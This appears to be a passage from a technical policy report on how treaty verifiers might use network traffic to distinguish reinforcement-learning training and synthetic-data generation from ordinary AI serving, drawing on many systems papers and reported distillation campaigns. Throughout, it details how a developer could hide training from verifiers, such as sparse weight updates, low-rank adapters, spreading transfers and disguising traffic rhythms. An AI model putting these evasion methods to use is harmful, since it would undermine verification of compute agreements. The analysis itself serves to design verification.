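When training and generation run on separate pools of GPUs, only the trainer's racks exchange gradients. Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestrRL*, mapped the traffic of such a run on 72 GPUs, 32 for training and 40 for generation. The training GPUs exchanged data in several patterns, including gradient synchronization between copies of the model. The generation GPUs communicated almost entirely within groups of eight, and each group ran one copy of the model. The training pool sent new weights to the generation pool in occasional bursts, separated by idle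 periods of seconds or more, and the generation pool sent rollouts back in small messages.

Their model had only 14 billion parameters, so a copy needed few GPUs. The same pattern should hold at the example site as long as each copy stays within a rack. RollArt's production run used five generation GPUs for every training GPU. At that ratio, the example site would have about 17 racks in the trainer and 83 in the generation pool. If not for the weight updates, a verifier who judged each rack by its own traffic would conclude that five-sixths of the site was serving.

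A smaller run might show no gradient traffic between racks. At the same ratio, a run on six racks would need only one for training. If that rack had enough memory for the trainer, which has to store much more than the weights, the gradients would never leave the rack.

What a tap records also depends on where it is placed. *RLBoost* points out that modern GPU clusters typically have a fast back-end network for traffic between accelerators and a separate, slower front-end network. On public clouds, generation servers may be connected to the trainer only through the front end, even in the same building. Taps on the back end would then record the gradients but miss the rollouts and the new weights. Li and colleagues describe generation pools spread over several clusters because large jobs no longer fit in one. In that case the rollouts and weights might leave the building, and a tap at its outer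 boundary could record them.

The direction of traffic, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest using to tell model loads from gradient synchronization, is also less informative than it first appears. *Laminar* (2025) describes a system that passes new weights along a chain of relays, one on each generation machine. A rack in the middle of the chain would receive a full set of weights and send one on. In RollArt, the trainer instead writes the weights to a storage service, and the generation servers fetch them from there. On those servers' links, this looks much like an ordinary model load.

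### Asynchronous runs and outdated weights

In a synchronous run, generation stops until the trainer has finished and sent new weights. This wastes a lot of accelerator time because rollouts vary so much in length, and every other server has to wait for the one generating the longest response. *Part II* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which the longest response was more than 20 times the median length. The paper's system, ROLL Flash, can instead run asynchronously, with generation and training on separate accelerators at the same time.

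RollArt also works this way and coordinates the two sides in six steps:

1. The software requests a batch for the trainer and waits until enough scored rollouts have accumulated.
2. It stops the generation servers from accepting new requests but keeps their unfinished rollouts.
3. The generation servers load the latest weights.
4. They start accepting requests again.
5. They use the new weights to recompute their stored intermediate results for the unfinished rollouts, and then continue those rollouts.
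6. Meanwhile, the trainer trains on the batch from step 1.

Prompt and tool traffic would briefly fall across the whole generation pool while the servers loaded weights. Gradient traffic would then start in the trainer as generation resumed. The pause can be short because the servers fetch much of the data while they are still generating. Gao and colleagues cut the pause from 157 seconds to 9.6 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model.

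Other systems don't pause all their servers at once. In Chikhi and colleagues' design, each server finishes the rollouts it is working on before it loads new weights. Li and colleagues' system also lets a server move its unfinished rollouts elsewhere first. Weight updates then reach different racks at different times, so a verifier who looked only for a simultaneous pause would miss them.

Asynchronous training can be unstable because the trainer learns from rollouts that older weights produced, so developers limit how old those weights can be. ROLL Flash sets an "asynchronous ratio", the maximum number of model updates by which the weights that started a rollout can lag behind the trainer's. RollArt allows a lag of one version by default and abandons any rollout that exceeds it. For Solar Open 2, Upstage applies the limit to individual tokens. It keeps a long rollout if enough of its tokens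 are recent, but ignores the older ones when computing gradients.

Chikhi and colleagues estimate the lag, in training steps, as:

lag ≈ batches waiting in the queue + (time to save, convert and load the weights + generation time) ÷ time per training step

In a test with an almost empty queue, this came to about 3.3 steps. The model learned to solve mazes about as well as in a synchronous run, although the comparison lasted only 30 iterations.

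A strict limit on how outdated rollouts can be helps the verifier because the trainer has to send new weights every few steps. A developer who wanted to hide the run could relax the limit, and Lu and colleagues found that suitable training methods can compensate for outdated rollouts. Developers have little other reason to relax it far, however. Gao and colleagues sped up each step by at most a factor of 1.22 when they allowed a lag of more than one version, and even with a limit of two, the model reached its target score slightly later. They tried limits only up to six, so their results do not show how much a developer would lose by updating the generation servers once a day.

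### How much of the work is generation

Lu and colleagues, citing two earlier papers, write that the rollout stage "typically accounts for over 70% of the total training time". Gao and colleagues measured a lower share, 54%, when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, but they counted only token generation. The 70% also includes time spent waiting for tools and test environments. Preparing those environments took another 15% of Gao and colleagues' run and training took 23%, so the two measurements are closer than they seem.

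Time is a poor guide to the number of operations, because generation is often limited by memory speed and leaves much of an accelerator's computing power unused. If the trainer uses every rollout once, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations by the usual approximation, even when it takes most of the time. Counting accelerators can also mislead, because some sit idle. In RollArt's production run, five-sixths of the GPUs generated rollouts, and the training GPUs sat idle for up to 62% of an iteration while they waited for enough rollouts. The same run could therefore comply with a treaty that limited training's share of accelerator-hours but violate one that limited its share of operations.

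Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, notes that developers often summarize post-training with one total operation count. He proposes that they also report how that total is split among generating rollouts, updating the weights and scoring. An inspector would need these figures to check a declared run against its traffic.

The size of reinforcement learning relative to pretraining is harder to establish. Upstage states that Solar Open 2 trained on about 12 trillion tokens before post-training, but its report does not cover the data used in the first two stages of post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some indication of how the best ratio changes with compute. Its experiments divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning, for models of 20 million parameters and up. With small budgets,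 the best results came from using most of the compute for pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning increased as the budget grew.

That is evidence about the best way to divide computation in an experiment, not about how any company divides its own. But if large developers follow the same pattern, more of the computation behind new models will take place on generation servers, where network taps provide less information.

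### Which links resemble serving

Traffic on the links that carry prompts, tool results and most scoring requests resembles serving traffic, because the generation servers take in and put out text. The link that carries rollouts to the trainer is similar in volume, but its data eventually reaches one trainer rather than the many users a serving rack would supply. To use this difference, a verifier would have to follow the data through any storage or scoring service in between, because a tap on the rack might record only a connection to that service.

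Gradient synchronization among the trainer's racks clearly resembles training. So does the exchange of intermediate numbers in Solar Open 2's distillation stage, at least in volume. Weight updates are more ambiguous. A single update could be an operator loading a new model, but an operator has little reason to load one onto a serving rack every few minutes. For a verifier who can see only the generation racks, these repeated loads are the strongest sign of reinforcement learning, as long as they remain large enough to notice.

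## Estimating the traffic of weight updates to generation servers

Weight updates stand out because a generation rack otherwise receives little but text. They are much larger than the text, recur throughout the run, and often reach many servers at about the same time. Every rack that generates rollouts needs them, even in a small run that sends no gradients between racks.

An operator can stagger the transfers, as in *RLBoost*. Shrinking them is harder, but engineers have recently made them much smaller, mainly so that reinforcement learning can run over cheaper networks.

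### A full update at the example site

The average traffic into one rack is:

bytes per second = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (compression factor × seconds between updates)

Suppose the trainer at the example site sends new weights every ten minutes. That is within the range of the earlier examples, from 215 seconds for Chikhi and colleagues to 1.5 hours for RollArt's longest iteration. With full BF16 weights (BF16 is the usual 16-bit format), the rack takes in:

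671 × 10⁹ × 2 ÷ 600 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁹ bytes per second, or 2.2 GB

That is about 1,550 times the token flow of 1.44 MB a second. If the operator compresses the updates 100-fold, they average 22 MB a second, or 16 times the token flow. If the operator also sends them only once an hour, they average 3.7 MB a second, less than three times the token flow.

How the weight updates compare with the token traffic depends on what the rack is generating. If each accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second instead of 10,000, the token traffic falls to a tenth, and the hourly compressed updates are 26 times as large. Programming tasks that resend their whole history increase the token traffic relative to the updates. At the 25-to-1 ratio of incoming to outgoing text in the earlier example, a rack sending 1.44 MB a second would receive 36 MB a second, which is more than the compressed ten-minute updates.

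These are averages, and an update normally arrives in a burst. The rack's ports could receive a full copy of the weights in less than half a second, so a meter that took a reading every second would record a spike even from a compressed update. But the operator can spread the transfer over the whole interval if the servers hold the incoming values until all have arrived, though rollouts then come from slightly older weights. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already transfers the next version while the servers generate with the current one. A rule based only on bursts would therefore be easy to evade, so a verifier can rely more on the average.

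### Why most stored weights stay the same

Large compression factors are possible because one step of reinforcement learning typically leaves about 99% of the weights on the generation servers unchanged. The trainer changes nearly all the weights in its master copy, which uses 32-bit numbers that can record very small changes. Most of these changes disappear when the trainer rounds the weights to BF16 for the servers, because BF16 has only seven bits for the fraction.

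*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually vanishes when the weight is rounded to BF16. The paper's learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is 0.000003, and Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes, moves a weight by about that much each step. A weight of 0.1 is in the middle of the usual range. BF16 values near it are about 0.0005 apart, so it would need roughly 160 steps in the same direction to get from one value to the next. If the master weights are spread evenly between BF16 values, about one in 160 weights of this size, or 0.6%, will cross a rounding boundary in each step.

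Measurements agree fairly well with this. Hu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with five kinds of reinforcement learning. Each update changed between 0.60% and 0.70% of the model's BF16 values, although it changed more than 99% of the 32-bit master weights. The BF16 share varies between models. It was below 0.5% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 after the first few updates, but Ruan and colleagues measured 1.85% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.56% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

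A higher learning rate would make more of the changes visible, but developers can't raise it much. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, training became unstable above about 0.000005. Pretraining uses rates roughly a hundred times higher than reinforcement learning does, according to Ruan and colleagues, so the same method would save much less there.

The share of values that change also depends on the number format. On the 30-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues found that 2.4% of values changed in FP16, a 16-bit format with a longer fraction than BF16, and only 0.066% in the 8-bit format FP8. If the FP8 figure held for the model at the example site, about 440 million values would change per update. With one byte for each value and four for its position, each update would be 2.2 GB. Sending one every ten minutes would average 3.7 MB a second, the same as the hourly BF16 updates. Operators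 already have a reason to generate rollouts in FP8, because it saves memory and computation.

### Sending only the changes

Hu and colleagues' system, SparseRL-Sync, takes advantage of this. After each step, the trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the old ones and lists the positions where they differ. If it takes several steps between transfers, it merges the lists. It then sends each changed position with its new value, and the generation server overwrites the old one. Skipping whole weight matrices and other arrays would save little, because about 94% of them contain at least one change.

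The positions take up more space than the values. A position takes four bytes and a value two, so each changed weight costs six bytes, compared with two bytes for every weight in a full update:

compression factor = 2 ÷ (share changed × 6)

When 1% of the weights change, the factor is therefore 33, not 100. Hu and colleagues raise the factor with two further lossless steps. They store the distance from one changed position to the next, which usually fits in two bytes, and compress the values to 60–70% of their original size. Each changed weight then takes as little as 3.2 bytes. At that size, with 0.62% of the weights changed, the factor is 2 ÷ (0.0062 × 3.2), or about 100.

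Across four models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, the updates were 32 to 54 times smaller than full BF16 weights before the extra compression and about 60 to 101 times smaller after it. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as the example model, Hu and colleagues project an update of 31.0 GB instead of 1,342 GB, a factor of 43. Their formula for the extra compression would reduce the update to 16.5 GB, a factor of 81. The hundredfold figure used above is therefore slightly favorable to the operator. With a factor of 81, the traffic would be 28 MB a second instead of 22.

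Sparse updates save this traffic without reducing accuracy. Hu and colleagues applied both a full and a sparse update at every transfer in a test run, and the resulting weights matched bit for bit. They also compared two 500-step training runs, one with each method, and the average rewards were 0.738095 and 0.738087. Rewards at individual steps differed slightly, presumably because the model samples its answers at random.

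Three other systems compress updates by factors ranging from 16 to about 130. Miahi and Belilovsky measured an average update of 108 MB for a 7-billion-parameter model whose full weights take 14 GB, a factor of about 130. Ruan and colleagues report a factor of 79 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, achieved an average factor of only 16 with a 30-billion-parameter model. Their factor is lower partly because they compared their files with full checkpoints of 44.5 GB, although the model's BF16 weights take 61 GB. At the example site, with an update every ten minutes, a factor of 16 would reduce the weight traffic to 140 MB a second, or 97 times the token flow, and a factor of 130 would reduce it to 17 MB a second, or 12 times the token flow.

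Peng and colleagues' work also suggests that sparse updates will spread beyond slow networks. Earlier systems had to keep a copy of the old weights to identify what had changed. Peng and colleagues instead recalculate the old weights by running Adam's last step backward, a small part of the model at a time. In their tests within a single cluster, this made updates up to 7.4 times faster than Miahi and Belilovsky's method and cut peak GPU memory by about 41% on the larger model. An operator with no interest in evading a treaty could adopt the method for its speed and memory savings.

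### Waiting longer between updates

The hourly figure of 3.7 MB a second is right only if an hour's changes compress as well as ten minutes' changes. That is unlikely, because small changes add up in the 32-bit master copy and more of them cross a rounding boundary as time passes. But the list of changed weights grows more slowly than the number of steps, because many weights change repeatedly. By the tenth update in one of Hu and colleagues' runs, about three-quarters of the changed positions had changed in an earlier update.

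Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the weights were unchanged after up to eight steps. They also cite earlier research in which 5% to 30% of the weights differed between checkpoints much further apart. The table applies these shares to the example model at 3.2 bytes per changed weight. The larger updates might need slightly fewer bytes per changed weight, since the changed positions would be closer together.

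| Share of weights changed | Where the share comes from | Update size | Average if sent hourly | Average if sent every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62% | One update of a 30-billion-parameter model | 13 GB | 3.7 MB/s | 0.3 MB/s |
| 2% | Upper bound for up to eight steps | 43 GB | 12 MB/s | 1.0 MB/s |
| 5% | Distant checkpoints, low end | 107 GB | 30 MB/s | 2.5 MB/s |
| 30% | Distant checkpoints, high end | 644 GB | 179 MB/s | 15 MB/s |

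If each training step takes ten minutes, an hourly update covers six steps. Up to 2% of the weights may have changed in that time, so the traffic could average as much as 12 MB a second, about eight times the token flow. In that case, updating hourly instead of after every step might only halve the traffic.

How long an operator can wait between weight updates depends more on the number of training steps than on elapsed time. Chikhi and colleagues, who refresh the weights after every step, warn that longer intervals may impair learning. In one set of experiments, Miahi and Belilovsky refreshed the generation servers every eight steps for Qwen models and every four for a Llama model, the longest intervals at which they found training stable. But an operator can also make each step longer by collecting more rollouts for it. Eight steps as long as RollArt's longest iteration would take 12 hours.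 With 2% of the weights changed, the updates would then average 1.0 MB a second, less than the token traffic. This calculation combines results from different systems, and Miahi and Belilovsky's models had at most 7 billion parameters, so it is not evidence that a run on the example model would learn well. Still, a verifier cannot assume that weight updates will always exceed the token traffic.

### How long a transfer takes

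Recent measurements of two systems using the same 30-billion-parameter model show that the duration of an update reveals little. Both systems sent all the weights, about 61 GB in BF16.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Shards Fly*, used servers that each had eight GPUs and 200 GB a second of network capacity. Full updates of five models, from 16 to 62 GB, took between 0.098 and 0.374 seconds, including the time to install the weights. During actual training of the 30-billion-parameter model, an update took longer, 1.03 to 1.26 seconds, because the servers also had to pause and resume generation. It took about 7 seconds with a widely used alternative.

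Chikhi and colleagues' system passed the weights through shared files, and an update took 182 seconds. The trainer took 23.5 seconds to save the weights, the generation side took 84.6 to convert them to its layout, and each copy of the model took 73.9 to load them. This was acceptable because a training step took 288 seconds and generation continued during the saving and conversion. Chikhi and colleagues estimate that each copy of the model still spent about 91% of its time generating.

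A tap that records traffic every second would show Xiao and colleagues' update as a brief spike and might show Chikhi and colleagues' as a few minutes of moderate traffic. The total amount of data sent is a more reliable measure than the rate, but it also depends on the format of the weights. Xiao and colleagues cut the total to 51% of its original size by converting the weights to FP8 before sending them.

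The estimate also depends on where the tap is placed. In Xiao and colleagues' system, generation servers forward the weights to each other, so the trainer sends 61 GB in total no matter how many copies of the model need them. A verifier who measured only the trainer's outgoing traffic would count one update even if several racks had each received it. Measuring the traffic entering each rack avoids this error.

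Honest operators have less reason to compress weight updates when transfers are fast. In Xiao and colleagues' training run, cutting the update time from about 7 seconds to about 1 second increased the number of tokens processed per second by only 5.5% to 6.7%, so a site with a network this fast could send full-size updates and lose little speed. Compression matters much more when the trainer and the generation servers are far apart.

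### Training and generation at distant sites

Full weight updates are slow over ordinary long-distance links. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run in which the new weights of a 32-billion-parameter model (62 GB) took an average of 14 minutes to reach the generation servers. Ruan and colleagues calculate that the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model (16 GB) would take 128 seconds to send at one gigabit per second, while generating a batch of rollouts takes about 45 seconds. With their compression factor of 79, the same update would take less than two seconds.

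They tested their system on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with machines in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. Training came within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal single-site run with a fast network, with no loss of accuracy. Miahi and Belilovsky ran their system over the public internet with generation servers around the world. Their 7-billion-parameter models improved steadily at mathematics and programming while the updates stayed near 108 MB.

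The programming-tool company Cursor also uses the method commercially on a much larger model, Composer 2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Ruan and colleagues report that its training used GPUs in three regions because no single region had room for the whole job. According to Hu and colleagues, Cursor's generation clusters rebuild the current weights from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage. A server that joins late would first need a full copy of an earlier version, but that transfer looks like any other model load.

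Weight updates sent between separate sites do not always need compression. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, with the trainer and the generation servers in different data centers. One copy of the weights crossed the slow link between them, and the other servers fetched theirs over the fast local network in 0.45 seconds. Each training step took 60 seconds, compared with 68 in a system where every group of servers fetched its own copy over the slow link.

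This kind of forwarding changes what a tap at a site's outer boundary records. Suppose the 83 generation racks from the earlier example are in another building, and one copy of each update crosses between the buildings every ten minutes. The tokens in the rollouts from all 83 racks total about 120 MB a second. A full update averages 2.2 GB a second, 19 times as much. Compressed 100-fold, the update averages 22 MB a second, less than a fifth of the rollout traffic, whereas weight traffic is usually much larger than rollout traffic. A verifier with taps on individual racks would still find that the compressed update averages 16 times the token flow at each rack.

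Trainers at different sites can reduce their traffic in a similar way. In another of Miahi and Belilovsky's methods, each trainer takes eight steps on its own before exchanging the resulting changes with the others. It sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 value and saves the rest for the next exchange. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each trainer sent 1.77 GB per exchange, more than 100 times less than if it had sent its gradients after every step, and the model learned about as well as in ordinary training. If the data per exchange grew in proportion to the model's size, a trainer at the example site would send about 156 GB every eight steps, or 32 MB a second with ten-minute steps. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this with only four trainers and on mathematics problems, so larger runs may need to exchange more. If the result holds for larger runs, an operator could cut the traffic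 from both gradients and weight updates to tens of megabytes a second.

### Low-rank adapters

An operator can also avoid large updates by training only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. For each large weight matrix, the trainer learns two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. A 7,000 by 7,000 matrix contains 49 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for it consists of a 7,000 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 7,000 matrix, which together contain 448,000 weights, or about 0.9% as many.

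The generation servers load the original model once, as serving racks do, and afterward need only the adapter. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all of an adapter's weights change at every update, so their system sends the whole adapter instead of a list of changes. The adapter is small enough that this doesn't matter. At the example site, an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model would be 13.4 GB, the same size as a full update compressed 100-fold. An adapter with 0.1% as many would be 1.34 GB, and if the trainer sent it every ten minutes, the traffic would average 2.2 MB a second.

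An adapter also stays the same size however long the operator waits between updates. Sending the smaller adapter every hour would average 0.37 MB a second, about a quarter of the token flow. Companies that offer customized models may routinely load adapters onto serving racks, so any transfers a verifier noticed might have an innocent explanation.

The main uncertainty is how much a model can learn through an adapter. An adapter restricts the changes that training can make, and a smaller one restricts them further. Hu and colleagues measured transfers of full models, not the quality of models trained with adapters, so the reduced traffic may come with a loss of quality that sparse updates avoid. An operator might accept that loss to stay hidden, especially when training on a narrow set of tasks.

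## Recognizing synthetic data generation among serving traffic

A site that only generates data for later training needs no weight updates, so the operator can load a finished model once and run it unchanged for months. The racks also have no gradients to exchange, so a network tap on one of them records one model load followed by text in both directions, just as it would on a serving rack.

A verifier would have to look at the requests, the amount of output or where the output goes to tell whether text was written for users or for training.

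### How developers make the data

The simplest way to generate synthetic data is to rewrite existing documents. Good web text became scarce as pretraining datasets grew to trillions of tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how developers responded by using small models to turn web pages into cleaner formats, such as question-and-answer pairs. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the model received one web page at a time with a fixed instruction to rewrite it as an English Wikipedia article. It wrote several versions of each page, which differed because of random sampling. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the source pages, and both went into the training mixture.

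A rack doing this at the example site would receive about 1.8 tokens for every token it generated. Generating at the full 720,000 tokens a second, it would receive 2.5 MB a second and send 1.4 MB. The real rate would be somewhat lower, because the accelerators also have to process the source pages.

The rewriting model can be small. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on about 600 trained models, and a single 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic data for them. A model of that size takes 14 GB and fits on one accelerator. A treaty that regulated only large models would not cover such a model.

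For mathematics and programming, developers can generate problems whose solutions a program can check. A model writes a problem and a test for it, the same model or another one attempts a solution, and an ordinary server runs the test. The developer keeps the attempts that pass. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu used a variant in which they turned public databases of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises, had an American laboratory's model solve them, and used a second American model to grade the answers.

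Sampling many attempts makes this work even on problems the model usually fails. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and makes 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97

On average, about three of the 16 attempts pass and the developer discards the rest. Reinforcement learning selects among rollouts in much the same way, but here the model does not change between batches.

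Distillation can train a student model on the teacher model's text alone or also on the probabilities the teacher assigned to other tokens. This choice greatly affects the traffic. The table gives the output of one rack at the example site, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and two bytes per probability unless stated otherwise.

| What the rack sends for each token | Bytes per token | Traffic |
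|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 2 | 1.4 MB/s |
| The token and its own probability (four bytes) | 6 | 4.3 MB/s |
| The token and the 20 likeliest alternatives, with four-byte indexes | 122 | 88 MB/s |
| The token in a chatbot's usual streaming format | about 200 | 145 MB/s |
| Intermediate numbers, as for Solar Open 2 | about 8,000 | 5.9 GB/s |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 256,000 | 184 GB/s |

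Sending the probability of every possible token would take more bandwidth than exchanging gradients in pretraining, which takes 134 GB per second in each direction, so any verifier with a network tap would notice it. But an operator who sent only the 20 most likely alternatives would use less bandwidth than a busy chatbot does, and sending only the text would add no traffic.

### A trillion tokens at the example site

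Developers already generate synthetic datasets almost as large as whole pretraining datasets. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) cites a project that rephrased two trillion tokens for the Nemotron-CC dataset and several recent models that trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. The paper's own dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens.

The benefits are harder to determine than the quantities. The same paper points out that earlier studies each reported gains over their own baseline, so their results do not show which method works best or how much the choice of generator matters. *BeyondWeb* similarly argues that researchers know synthetic data can help but not what determines when it does. The size of the benefit matters because a treaty could ignore bulk generation if the benefit were small. The computing power that developers devote to it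 suggests that they expect a worthwhile benefit, and the fine-tuning gains in mathematics that Erben and colleagues cite show that the benefit can be large on a narrow task.

Suppose the operator of the example site wants a trillion tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator:

7,200 accelerators × 10,000 = 7.2 × 10⁷ tokens per second

10¹² ÷ (7.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 13,900 seconds, or about 3.9 hours

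At 1,000 tokens a second, generation takes about 39 hours. At two bytes per token, the output is 2 TB, which is one and a half times the size of the model's weights and would fit on an ordinary hard drive.

A trillion tokens is a lot of text by the standards of commercial serving. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers every request that a commercial platform with about 315,000 users handled in a year. The platform's models took in 35.8 trillion tokens and generated 2.5 trillion. At the faster rate, the example site could generate 2.5 trillion tokens in less than ten hours.

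An operator who wanted to avoid attention would use only part of the site. Five of the 100 racks could generate the trillion tokens in a little over three days at the faster rate, or 32 days at the slower one, while the other 95 served users. A verifier who looked only at the site's total output might see nothing unusual.

### Activity around the clock

User traffic rises and falls with people's daily schedules. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, it peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time, fell overnight and at weekends, and kept this pattern all year. A batch job can run at any hour, so a rack that produces output at the same rate at 4 a.m. as at 4 p.m. might be generating synthetic data.

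It might also be running automated agents, programs that use a model and tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two weeks of requests on an agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. Automated triggers started 36% of the tasks, and those tasks were spread much more evenly over the day than the ones users started. Many were routine jobs that repeated every few minutes.

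The daily rhythm would be harder to see in GPU utilization than in requests. On that platform, requests fell on weekday nights to 17.6% of the daytime level, but GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%, so an honest site can look busy all night.

Operators also have an ordinary commercial reason to fill quiet hours with batch work, such as summarizing a client's documents. A developer who generated synthetic data only while users were asleep would be using idle hardware sensibly, and would give each rack a steady load that does not follow users' schedules. The developer could also give the rack's traffic a daily rhythm with a few lines of scheduling code.

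### The balance of input and output

A verifier can measure the ratio of incoming to outgoing text without reading the text. Agents receive far more text than they generate. The median request in Zheng and colleagues' data had 70,026 tokens of input and 188 of output. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found medians of about 119,000 tokens of earlier history, 875 of new input and 214 of output. If the software resends the whole history each time, the rack receives about 560 tokens for each one it generates. If the servers store the history and receive only new input, the ratio falls to about four.

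Rewriting documents has an input-to-output ratio of about 1.8, and solving short mathematics problems has one well below 1. Both are low by the standards of agent traffic, but some innocent workloads have low ratios too. Nixon and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, the model at the example site, had long outputs relative to its inputs because it writes out its reasoning. A user who asks it a hard two-sentence question and gets several pages back produces the same ratio as a developer collecting worked solutions.

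An operator could also disguise the ratio by sending a rack old transcripts that the rack never processes, which would add incoming traffic without using any accelerator time.

### Templated prompts and repeated samples

Bulk generation tends to reuse the same instruction. The rewriting program above, for example, changes only the web page from one request to the next. A verifier could look for such repetition without reading the prompts. *SMetric* (2026) measured how much text different requests shared by recording hashes of their content, and a verifier could collect similar hashes if the operator gave it access to the unencrypted requests.

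However, commercial software is full of templates. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) describes multi-agent applications whose requests share a long opening and differ only in a short ending. Serving software exploits this by keeping intermediate results for text it has already processed. In Zheng and colleagues' data, it could reuse these results for 98.1% of the median request's input.

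Document rewriting is less repetitive than that. If a 100-token instruction precedes a 1,243-token web page, only 7% of the prompt repeats. A verifier who searched for heavily templated traffic would find mostly agents, while a search for lightly templated traffic would return new conversations as well as rewriting. Hashes of this kind are also easy to defeat because they match only exact tokens, so changing one word at the start of each instruction would be enough.

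Taking many samples from the same prompt is more unusual. Agents sometimes split a task into branches that continue from the same point, but Zheng and colleagues found that only 0.225% of the request pairs that branched this way overlapped in time. A rack that kept generating 16 answers to one prompt at the same time would stand out on the platform they studied.

The innocent explanation would be evaluation, because testers repeat each question to get a reliable average, or a product that generates several answers and shows the user the best. The number of tokens helps to tell evaluation from bulk generation. A thorough test with 1,000 problems, 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt takes 640 million tokens, which the example site could generate in nine seconds. An operator who called a trillion tokens an evaluation would have to explain why it was more than 1,500 times as large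 as that test. This comparison works only if the verifier can add up the samples, and an operator could make that harder by spreading the 16 attempts over a week and several racks.

### Output that goes to storage

Answers to users leave the site for many destinations, while synthetic data accumulates in storage until a trainer needs it. A verifier who could trace output to a single storage system would have reason to suspect that it is synthetic data.

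Sending outputs to storage is not a reliable sign of synthetic data generation, because batch customers also collect their results from storage and many services log what their models write. The number of destinations is not reliable either, because one product can fill an entire data center. The two clusters in *SMetric* each had at least thousands of accelerators and served only agents for a single coding product. If all their answers passed through the same gateway, a network tap would record only one destination.

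The 2 TB would not stand out among the site's outgoing data. With every rack serving at full speed, the example site sends out 144 MB of bare tokens a second, or about 12 TB a day, so a trillion tokens is about four hours' normal output. If the trainer is on the same site, the data does not have to leave it at all.

Combining the signs would rule out some innocent workloads, but not all. A publisher might, for example, pay to have its archive translated. The job runs day and night, uses one instruction throughout, produces about as much text as it takes in, and stores all the output. Its traffic would match that of a rewriting job on every sign except repeated sampling, which rewriting doesn't require. Replay wouldn't distinguish them either, because a registered model produced the output in both cases. The difference is whether someone later trains on the text, which the publisher could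 also decide to do.

### What Anthropic could detect

Companies that sell access to their models have a similar need to detect competitors who use the outputs for distillation. They know far more about their customers than a treaty's verifier would, so their experience gives some idea of how well detection can work under favorable conditions.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million attributed to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

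Single prompts often looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Accounts linked to DeepSeek also sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. Some of their requests asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which would make it a scoring model for reinforcement learning.

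The distillers could obscure these patterns. One proxy service, which resold access to Claude, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic's September report described further campaigns on a much larger scale. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
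|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic says Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It also says Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before answering.

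Even this campaign was small compared with what a large site can generate. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, which the example site could generate in 70 minutes at 10,000 tokens a second per accelerator, or in 12 hours at 1,000. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation substantially improved models with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This is a serious problem for a verifier who relies on volume, because a threshold set to catch a trillion tokens of pretraining data would miss a distillation dataset a tenth that size, which might improve the student model more.

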